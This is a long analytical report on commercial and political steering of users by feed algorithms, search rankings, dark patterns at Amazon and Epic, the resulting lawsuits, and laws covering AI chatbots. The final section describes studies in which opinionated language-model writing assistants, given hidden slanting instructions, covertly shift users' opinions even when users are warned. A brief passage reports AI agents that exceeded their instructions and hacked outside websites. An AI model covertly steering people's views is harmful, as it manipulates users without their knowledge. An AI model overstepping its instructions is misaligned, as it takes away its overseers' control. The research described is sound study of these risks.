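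A better-known Facebook experiment found a much smaller effect. For one week in January 2012, the company hid some of the emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that when people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points. The standardised effect was tiny (0.02), and word counts are a crude measure of mood. The effect on activity was more noticeable. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, compared with 0.3% for people who saw fewer negative ones. A company that wants its users to post therefore has some commercial reason not to make their feeds gloomier.

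The experiment caused an outcry because Facebook had not asked the participants for permission. Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published it, wrote that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research subjects.

The largest claims about political influence concern search engines. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections*, ran five randomised experiments. Participants said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine, and then chose again. Everyone had access to the same web pages, but for some groups the pages that favoured one candidate were ranked first. In most of the experiments, Americans chose between two Australian politicians they barely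 knew. The last involved 2,150 Indian voters in a real national election. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and that the bias could be hidden from most people.

Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, shows that this figure is badly inflated. In the Indian experiment, the candidates the rankings favoured gained a net 77 supporters among the 2,150 participants, or 3.6%. Epstein and Robertson divided the 77 by the 728 participants who had supported the favoured candidate from the start, which gives 10.6%. They then reached about 20% by leaving out people who had turned against the favoured candidate, reasoning that a search engine could learn not to show them the biased ranking. The 80% figure that Epstein has quoted in interviews came from one of many demographic subgroups, and searching through enough subgroups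 will usually turn up a large number by chance. Zweig estimates that 2% to 4% of all voters shifted, depending on the candidate.

Even that result is hard to apply to an election, because the participants answered immediately after a single search session, while real voters also hear from rival campaigns and their families, and have weeks to forget what they read. Still, an effect of 1% that lasted until election day would decide some close races. The ability to influence elections seems real but modest.

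### Steering for engagement

Around 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by how likely people were to click on them and started ranking by how long they were likely to watch. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. The company kept the change and set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

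Gamba and colleagues describe two explanations for the change. YouTube's explanation is that counting clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, while watching to the end is a sign that people liked the video. The other is that longer sessions contain more advertisements. Both may be true, so it is hard to tell from this case whether YouTube was serving its users or steering them. But YouTube could have pursued quality in other ways, such as asking viewers afterwards whether their time had been well spent, and it chose a main measure that also tracked revenue.

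In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, and said he expected this to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, found another motive in leaked documents. Comments and other interactions had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually leave. Under the new system, a like earned a post 1 point, a reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30.

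Posts that provoke outrage draw many comments. Facebook's researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content, and European political parties told the company they had made their posts more negative to keep their reach. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the system predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. According to a 2020 internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this fix across the platform if it materially reduced interactions.

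*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how Facebook changed the weight it gave to reactions. From 2017, an angry face counted five times as much as a like. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. The company reduced the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The extra misinformation could reasonably be seen as unintended before the 2019 finding, but Facebook then chose to keep the weight above zero despite knowing the risk.

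Keeping the weight may not even have been profitable. When Facebook cut it to zero, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before. A company acts on the gain it expects, and Facebook seems to have expected a loss that did not happen. This makes it harder to infer a company's incentives from its accounts, because executives can be wrong about what is profitable.

The best evidence that incentive drove Facebook's choices is another ranking test, reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and used it to rank the bad posts lower. The strong version worked, but people also opened Facebook less often. Facebook then tested a weaker version, which left more of the bad posts in place but did not reduce visits, and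 adopted it. Facebook was technically able to use either version, so ability cannot explain the choice.

### When companies gave engagement up

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Its examples included miracle cures for serious illnesses and claims that the earth is flat. In December it reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70%. A company that wanted only watch time probably would not have chosen to make this change.

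YouTube also risked losing advertisers, though. Large advertisers had pulled their spending in 2017 after finding their ads next to extremist videos, and some did so again in early 2019 over predatory comments on videos of children. Borderline videos made up less than 1% of what was on the site, so demoting them cut watch time little, if at all. Goodrow wrote that when YouTube had earlier demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Gamba and colleagues also cite research reporting that YouTube designed its safeguards to limit any loss of watch time.

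Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason for restraint in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which draws on a workshop with people from several platforms. They find strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back. But adding other signals, such as estimates of a post's quality or users' survey answers about individual posts, can retain even more users, sometimes after an initial drop in engagement. Facebook's analysts described a similar pattern in 2022. When the company sent some users far fewer notifications, those users visited less at first, but after about a year they visited more than users who received the usual number.

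As the profit condition implies, the most profitable feed for a patient company is probably less aggressive than the one that performs best in a two-week test. This evidence may be skewed, because much of it comes from what companies chose to publish, and they are more likely to publish cases in which doing the decent thing was also profitable.

### The thin evidence on votes

No evidence this detailed has emerged of feed or search companies trying to decide elections. In response to Epstein and Robertson's work, Google told Communications of the ACM that it had never re-ranked results to manipulate users' feelings and that doing so would undermine trust in the company. The denial is weak evidence, but the reason is plausible. Google earns most of its money from advertising and would risk much of that income for an election result of uncertain value. Robertson later worked with other colleagues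 to audit the search results of 187 people in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018). Results near the top of the page leaned slightly less to the left than those near the bottom, which one would not expect if Google were secretly helping Democrats.

Facebook made at least one ranking decision with politics in mind. *How Mark Zuckerberg Learned Politics* (Seetharaman and Glazer, 2020) reported that when the company planned to reduce political news in late 2017, its policy executives worried about the effect on right-wing sites. Engineers revised the change so that it hit left-leaning sites such as Mother Jones harder than they had first intended, and Zuckerberg approved it. Facebook denied that it meant to affect individual publishers. If the report is right, the company probably wanted to avoid trouble with the Republicans then in power rather than help them win.

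X, formerly Twitter, is the exception, and its owner's motives were not mainly financial. On 12 February 2023, a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew about 29 million views, while a similar one by Elon Musk drew about 9 million. *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) reported that about 80 engineers worked overnight to address the gap and that the company then boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. The next day, many users found their feeds full of his posts. Musk denied that his posts had received more than their normal reach.

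Schiffer and Newton had reported the previous week that Musk fired an engineer who suggested that his reach was falling because the public was losing interest in him, which is further evidence of what he wanted. Other companies could have boosted their chief executives' posts just as easily, but Musk cared intensely about his audience, and no board or outside shareholder could stop him.

It is less clear whether X later used its feed for a political campaign. *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% from about 13 July 2024, a larger increase than for comparable accounts. Musk endorsed Donald Trump that day, which could have prompted a change in the algorithm. But a gunman also shot Trump that day, and an endorsement by the platform's owner is news, so Musk's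 posts may have drawn more views without any such change. Data from outside the company cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Turning the algorithm off and on

Several large experiments have tested whether ordinary feed ranking, without any such intervention, changes political opinions. For three months around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics replace the ranked feeds of consenting users with chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not measurably change. A companion study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced posts from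 like-minded sources by about a third and also found no effect on polarisation.

The effect on time spent shows why Facebook prefers the ranked feed. The absence of political effects is harder to interpret. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the same election, so users who kept the ranked feed were not seeing Facebook's usual ranking.

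An experiment on X suggests a second problem with the Facebook experiments, which only ever turned the ranking off and so could have missed influence that lasts after the ranking stops. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views of the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump. People who switched the other way did not become less conservative on these subjects. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped.

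This is good evidence of ability, but it does not show that Musk chose the tilt. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) compared users of the ranked feed with a control group of nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological one. Before Musk bought the company, the ranking already amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. A system that rewards engagement can favour one side simply because that side's posts get more responses.

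### What the courts added in 2026

The main penalties for engagement steering have come from cases about children. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. At the maximum of $5,000 each, this came to $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered changes lasting five years. These include monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. Meta said it would appeal. The case also concerned sexual exploitation and false assurances about safety, so only part of the sum is a penalty for addictive design.

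The total of $942 million was small for Meta. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) compares it with the company's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, so it equals less than six days' earnings. Meta's share price fell by less than half a percent.

The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was only $6 million, and a judge has since let it stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July. But many other plaintiffs had brought similar claims, and the companies became less willing to face juries. Meta settled a second Los Angeles case during jury selection at the end of October. Snap, the other defendant, settled days later, according to Law360's *Snap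 Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

The largest settlement came in August, during a trial over the states' claims. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion. That is more than three months' profit for the company. The agreement, which needs court approval, also sets a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

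A sum of that size could change a company's calculations, but the bill came ten years after Instagram adopted its engagement-ranked feed in 2016. If its executives had known then that they would face a $17.1 billion bill in ten years, and had discounted it by 10% for each year until it was due, it would have counted as about $6 billion in their decision. But they could reasonably have thought that it would never come.

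Some critics think it should not have. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the idea of social media addiction behind the verdicts, and that plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. If so, the penalties are a poor measure of harm, but they would still raise the expected cost of designing for engagement, at least where the users are children in the United States.

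The settlement requires Meta to make the changes regardless of what it now thinks of the profits, so its compliance will not show whether fines deter steering. How Meta treats users the agreement does not protect will be more informative. If it also steers adults less, or teenagers in countries that have not sued, fear of another lawsuit is a likely reason.

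## Amazon Prime and Epic Games: design tricks and what enforcement changed

Dark patterns are interface designs that lead users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a button labeled "free shipping" that starts a paid subscription. Such a button takes almost no resources to make, whereas ranking a feed for a billion people takes engineers, data and a great deal of computing. Since nearly any company can use dark patterns, whether a company does should depend mostly on what it stands to gain and lose.

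### How common the tricks are and how well they work

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues used a program to visit about 11,000 popular shopping sites, add products to the basket and go on to the checkout, saving the text along the way. They searched this text for dark patterns and found 1,818 on 1,254 sites, or about 11%. The true share is higher, because searching only text misses tricks that depend on colour or layout. Of these sites, 183 used plainly deceptive designs, such as a "limited-time" discount that restarts whenever the page reloads.

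Lack of skill did not hold the other sites back, because they could get dark patterns ready-made. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 companies that supply them, two of which openly advertised deceptive messages. More popular sites were more likely to use dark patterns, which fits the incentive explanation, since a trick that catches one visitor in a hundred earns more on a busy site. But busy sites also have more ability, because they have more visitors to test designs on, and the tricks may have helped some of these sites grow.

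Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how well such designs work in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They offered Americans a fictitious plan to protect their data against identity theft. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which recommended accepting and asked people who declined for a reason. A third group also saw further screens, with enforced waits and a confusingly worded final question. Acceptance was 11% in the first group, 26% in the second and 42% in the third. Raising the plan's price made little difference to acceptance in the groups that saw dark patterns.

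Some participants gave up partway. Strahilevitz (2022), in slides for California's privacy agency, also counted these people as refusals, which lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%. This drop implies that roughly one person in eight abandoned the aggressive version, which also made people angry. The mild version provoked no comparable backlash. A company that wants repeat customers therefore has good reason to prefer the mild version, which more than doubles sign-ups and loses little goodwill.

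### Joining Prime and leaving it

Amazon Prime costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States and includes fast delivery and video streaming. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over how people joined and left Prime. Most of the detail here comes from the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), which quotes internal Amazon documents extensively. The complaint gives only the FTC's side, and many figures are blacked out in the public version. Amazon denied the claims and later settled without admitting wrongdoing.

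Amazon showed non-members at least one offer of Prime before they placed an order. The best-known version filled a whole page, and shoppers had to respond to it to reach the checkout. Clicking a large orange button labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" enrolled them in Prime. To decline, they had to find a much less conspicuous link saying that they did not want fast, free shipping. The terms appeared in small print.

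On phones, a panel with the sign-up button covered the lower half of the screen, where the terms continued. Tapping the button enrolled the shopper before she had bought anything. The final page then showed an order total without Prime's price and gave her no way to remove Prime.

Joining Prime took one or two clicks, but cancelling online took longer. From 2016 until April 2023, members who wanted to cancel online went through a process that Amazon called Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. On a computer, a member first had to find the membership page and click "End Membership". Clicking it led to a page about the benefits she had used, then a page of discounts and other payment plans, and then a page with five options, of which only the last cancelled at once. The shortest route took six clicks, and most of the other links along the way took her out of the process without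 cancelling her membership. On a phone, the process took eight pages.

According to the complaint, Amazon judged its cancellation process by how many cancellations it prevented. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites leaked documents showing that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. Some members may have changed their minds when they saw a discount, but Amazon's own researchers reported that others left the process early because they thought they had already cancelled.

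### What the clearer designs did to sign-ups

Amazon's staff tried to fix the sign-up pages several times. In 2018 a team tested a button reading "Start your 30-day FREE trial", a plain "No Thanks" option, and a price that people could see without reading the small print. Sign-ups fell, but the size of the drop is redacted in the complaint.

Executives from two departments met that September to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The department that ran Prime opposed the changes, and Amazon judged it largely by subscriber numbers. The department that studied shoppers' complaints supported them, and Amazon judged it partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. Both departments had the same test results, and Amazon could have used either design. They disagreed because their targets differed. Outsiders are unlikely to get much more direct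 evidence of how incentives affect design decisions.

The Prime department won the dispute. When it reached a more senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, in June 2019, he asked for improvements only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon adopted clearer pages in the United States, with a real button for declining and a visible price. Subscriptions fell again. By November Prime was clearly going to miss its financial goals, and in December the executives Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani decided to go back to an earlier design.

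A fall in sign-ups is an inexact measure of how many people were tricked, because some shoppers who turned Prime down once they saw the price might have been happy members. But Amazon had other evidence that many people joined by accident, including surveys in which departing members said they had never meant to sign up. According to the complaint, when designers asked Lindsay about the dark patterns, he said that people who joined unknowingly would discover what a great programme Prime was and stay.

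A 2020 internal Amazon memo criticised the company for judging experiments only by sign-ups and paid members, and proposed also considering trust in the brand. In terms of the profit condition, Amazon was measuring g precisely and hardly measuring L. A company that does this will steer its users more than its own long-term interest justifies.

The executives finally acted because of the threat of punishment. In early 2021 Lindsay asked for another review, mentioning press attention and the risk of regulatory action in some countries. The resulting memo still advised against clearer sign-up pages because of the shock to business performance. On 16 March the FTC sent Amazon a formal demand for information. In May, the complaint says, Amazon decided to change its sign-up and cancellation processes under pressure from American and European regulators.

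### The $2.5 billion settlement

The FTC relied heavily on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on internet subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels. It requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing information, obtain informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. On 17 September 2025, days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the disclosure requirement by collecting billing information before disclosing the terms. *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (Morton, 2025) quotes his finding that no reasonable jury could side with Amazon on this point. Chun left the jury to decide whether the cancellation process was simple.

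The jury never reached a verdict because Amazon settled on the second day of an expected 30-day trial, agreeing to a $1 billion civil penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds (Alston & Bird, 2025). Amazon's share price hardly moved. The company takes in the $2.5 billion total every 33 hours, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*.

Whether the settlement deters such tricks depends on how much they earned, not on Amazon's total sales. The FTC's lawyer told jurors that Amazon had estimated more than 35 million unintended sign-ups over seven years, according to *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon* (2025). Spread over 35 million people, $2.5 billion is about $71 each, or slightly less than five months of Prime at the current price. If the average unwilling member paid for longer than that before noticing, Amazon collected more in fees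 than it paid in the settlement. Many probably cancelled during the free trial and paid nothing. In a memo, Amazon sorted the people who complained by whether they had paid for one, three, six or twelve months, but the share in each group is redacted in the public version of the FTC's complaint. This calculation also leaves out members' shopping at Amazon, which is higher than other people's, and the fees from people whom Iliad kept from leaving.

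If the refunds equal Amazon's gain, the company made $1.5 billion from the tricks and had to pay $2.5 billion once caught. An executive who foresaw that bill would still have expected to profit if the chance of having to pay it was below 60%. The chance must have looked far smaller. The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that this was only the third case in which the FTC had won a civil penalty under ROSCA, which was then 15 years old.

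Judge Chun held that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable for any violations by Amazon that the FTC proved at trial. His ruling may have worried managers more than the money did, because a fine that may name them personally is harder to ignore than one that shareholders will pay years later.

The case also shows that a company can hide evidence about its steering even when users can see the steering itself. Every customer could see the buttons, and consumer groups had criticised the cancellation process more than four years before the settlement (Electronic Privacy Information Center, *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices*, 2025). But outsiders could not see that Amazon had tested clearer pages and withdrawn them. The FTC alleges that Amazon first offered it the files of eight of the roughly 500 employees who might have had relevant material, and that the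 gaps might have gone unnoticed if Business Insider had not published leaked documents in March 2022.

### Fortnite's purchase buttons

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a free game that makes money by selling costumes and other virtual items. In December 2022 it agreed to pay $245 million to settle FTC charges over purchases players had not meant to make. According to the FTC, inconsistent button layouts meant a player could buy something with a single press while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Until 2018, children could spend on a parent's saved card without further approval. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card company, so a parent who objected to one purchase could lose everything the family had bought. The company had received more than a million complaints.

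As in the Amazon case, the FTC alleged that Epic's staff had raised concerns and that the company had used internal tests. Epic allegedly used them to make the cancellation and refund options harder to find. A separate $275 million penalty concerned children's privacy.

The whole $245 million was for refunds, with no additional fine, and by mid-2025 the FTC had sent nearly $200 million of it to players. If Epic gained about $245 million from the tricks, it broke even after being caught, so the tricks would have been profitable on average at any chance of discovery below 100%. Even if Epic gained somewhat less, the amount was small compared with Fortnite's revenue, which exceeded $9 billion in 2018 and 2019 combined.

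When Epic settled, it said it had changed the game so that players had to hold down a button to buy, could cancel a purchase immediately, and could choose whether to save their card details. It blamed old laws that do not specify how games should work. The changes came while the FTC was pursuing the company, so they are some evidence that enforcement affects conduct, though complaints from a million customers might eventually have had the same effect.

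### Where conduct changed and where it did not

Amazon offers a better test, because it treated Europeans and Americans differently. In the spring of 2021 it started work on a shorter cancellation process for the European Union. European members could cancel in two clicks from July 2022, under an agreement with the European Commission. American members had to use the longer process, Iliad, until April 2023, two months before the FTC sued. For those nine months, Amazon had a working two-click process but used it only where regulators had secured one, so technical ability cannot explain the difference.

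MediaPost's *Amazon Used Dark Patterns to Dupe Prime Subscribers* reports the FTC's complaint that cancelling Prime from Amazon's home page still took five clicks on a computer and six on a phone after the 2023 revision.

The settlement seems to have changed Amazon's practices less than the investigation had. Amazon said the required sign-up and cancellation process largely matched what it had been doing for several years, according to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*. But the order makes it harder for Amazon to return to its earlier practices. Proskauer's *Beyond the Click to Cancel Rule* explains that for the next decade Amazon must show a clearly labelled option to decline, disclose the terms before it takes billing information, and let people cancel through the medium they used to join.

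There is little sign that these cases made other companies more careful. In early 2024, more than a year after the Epic settlement and several months into the Amazon case, consumer authorities from many countries examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions and found that about 76% used at least one possible dark pattern. This share is not comparable with the 11% that Mathur and colleagues found, because people did the checking rather than a text-reading program, and subscription sellers have more to gain from such tricks than ordinary shops.

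In April 2025 the FTC sued Uber, alleging that cancelling an Uber One subscription could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber denied the claims. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026) reports that in October 2026, a year after Amazon's settlement, the FTC and two states sued a contact lens retailer, partly over its disclosure of how to cancel automatic refills. Such lawsuits show that a record penalty for one seller did not lead every other seller to change, but they can't be used to count the sellers that did, because they target the ones that did not.

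A general rule might have done more. In October 2024 the FTC adopted its click-to-cancel rule, which would have required nearly all sellers of subscriptions to make cancelling as easy as signing up. On 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with its main provisions, a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits that the law requires for any rule with an annual effect of more than $100 million on the economy.

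In principle, this works like removing a penalty, so if incentive matters, some companies should have shelved the simpler processes they had just prepared. But ROSCA still applied, and California had tightened its own subscription law a week earlier, so the legal risk fell less than it seemed from the headlines. The Amazon settlement followed within three months. In December 2025 the FTC invited comments on a petition to restart the rulemaking, and it has continued to bring individual cases. One ended in August 2026 with a bill payment company paying $2.1 million over undisclosed fees and misleading claims about its relationship with billers, according to *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (August 25, 2026)* (2026).

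### The laws that reach AI deployers

ROSCA covers how a company sells a chatbot subscription, but not what the chatbot then tells the subscriber. Three broader laws matter most for what the chatbot says.

| Law | What it forbids | Main limit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Usually no fine for a first violation | Depends on the order or rule broken |
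| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or seriously impair free and informed choice | Covers online platforms only | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | AI that distorts behaviour through manipulation or by exploiting certain vulnerabilities | Requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

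Under the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. Having a chatbot present a paid recommendation as impartial advice would seem to qualify. FTC attorney Michael Atleson wrote in 2023 that people should know when an AI system's answer steers them toward a product because of a commercial relationship.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Unfairness is a more likely basis than deception for a case against a chatbot that says nothing false but plays on a user's loneliness. Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* explains that manipulative designs are harder to prosecute when they do not deceive, although Strahilevitz notes there that regulators have more leeway with the word "unfair"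 than with "deceptive".

The penalty is the weak point. The FTC can generally fine a company only for breaking a specific rule, an earlier order or a statute such as ROSCA. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of making first offenders return money through the courts. Epic's refunds show that a company may still agree to pay a large sum. But a deployer that slants its chatbot's advice for the first time faces a much smaller F than Amazon did, unless state laws or private lawsuits add to it.

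The two European laws allow much larger fines, but each has a gap in how it covers chatbots. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, which store and publish content for their users. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that description well. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine adds a duty to assess and reduce risks but does not by itself bring the service under Article 25. The article also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, including a good deal of commercial steering. National authorities enforce those laws.

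The Commission's first fine under the act, in December 2025, involved Article 25. X's blue check mark had once meant that the company had verified who held an account. X then let anyone buy one, which the Commission considered deceptive. It fined X €120 million for this and two unrelated breaches.

Article 5 of the AI Act fits chatbots better and has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes them, or is reasonably likely to cause them, significant harm. A second ban covers exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company can violate Article 5 without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, if its system has that effect.

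The harm requirement lets most commercial steering through. A chatbot that hides its commission and sells a customer a flight for €200 more than she needed to pay has deceived her, but €200 may not count as significant harm, whereas talking a confused pensioner out of his savings surely would. Under the act's preamble, harms can build up over time, which a regulator could perhaps use against a chatbot that costs its users a little every week, but common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Regulators have been able to impose fines since August 2025, but none seems to have publicly fined anyone for manipulation under Article 5 so far.

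The US FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The investigation is based on the ban on unfair or deceptive acts, but the agency has not said which conduct it is examining, as Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes.

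Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the investigation to AI agents that exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites, so steering is probably not the main concern. Still, the FTC can demand internal documents, and a company that has tested how far its chatbot can push users toward a purchase or a longer conversation may have to hand over the results.

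## AI writing assistants and political chatbots: how far hidden influence moves opinion

When an AI system shifts people's opinions of a policy, nothing alerts them the way a charge on a card statement could alert someone who joined Amazon Prime by accident. Researchers can detect the shift only by comparing many people who used a slanted system with many who did not.

### An assistant with an opinion

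In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "latent persuasion" for opinion change that comes from a language model's suggestions rather than from open argument. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided, while the others had an assistant that worked like predictive text in an email program. When a writer paused, the assistant displayed a continuation of her sentence in grey after about a second and a half. She could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

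The suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model. The researchers had it argue that social media is good for society when assisting 508 participants, and that it is bad when assisting the other 491. The software did this by inserting a hidden one-line instruction before each participant's text. When writers argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions tended to match their view, so the software repeated the instruction just before their latest sentence.

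A separate group of 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and those with the hostile assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Participants also answered a survey without the assistant, because their posts contained the assistant's words as well as their own and so could not alone show that opinions had changed. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The two assistants shifted answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations in their respective directions, which researchers usually call a small effect.

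Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), and the assistants moved the average post by 0.29. Participants earned $1.50 for the task, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant, and participants wrote 63% without accepting any of its text.

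Haste therefore explains part of the shift in the posts, but probably not all of it. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose how long to spend, and slower writers may differ in other ways. The survey is better evidence against the convenience explanation because accepting a suggestion saved no effort there.

It is less clear how the assistant changed opinions. People's posts leaned towards its side from the first sentence and the slant did not grow, which suggests that its arguments did not gradually convince them. Their opinions may have changed because people partly infer what they believe from what they have just written.

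Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those the assistant agreed with said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. A company that slanted a writing tool would probably get few complaints, mostly from people it had failed to persuade.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. They did not ask for opinions before the task because they worried that people would then stick to their answers. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the experiment could not measure how much any individual's opinion changed.

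### Larger experiments and warnings that failed

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, working with Jakesch and others, addressed several of these limits in two experiments with 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose AI assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and moved less, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect.

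About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and the shift appeared among them too, so seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift opinion. But these people chose to reject the suggestions, so they are not a random group, and comparing them with the whole control group could mislead.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. The effect therefore also occurs on subjects that people have already thought about.

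The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion. This surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT discussed an economic question with 2,144 Americans and tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. It persuaded people less if they had first read that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) likewise found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on British policy questions.

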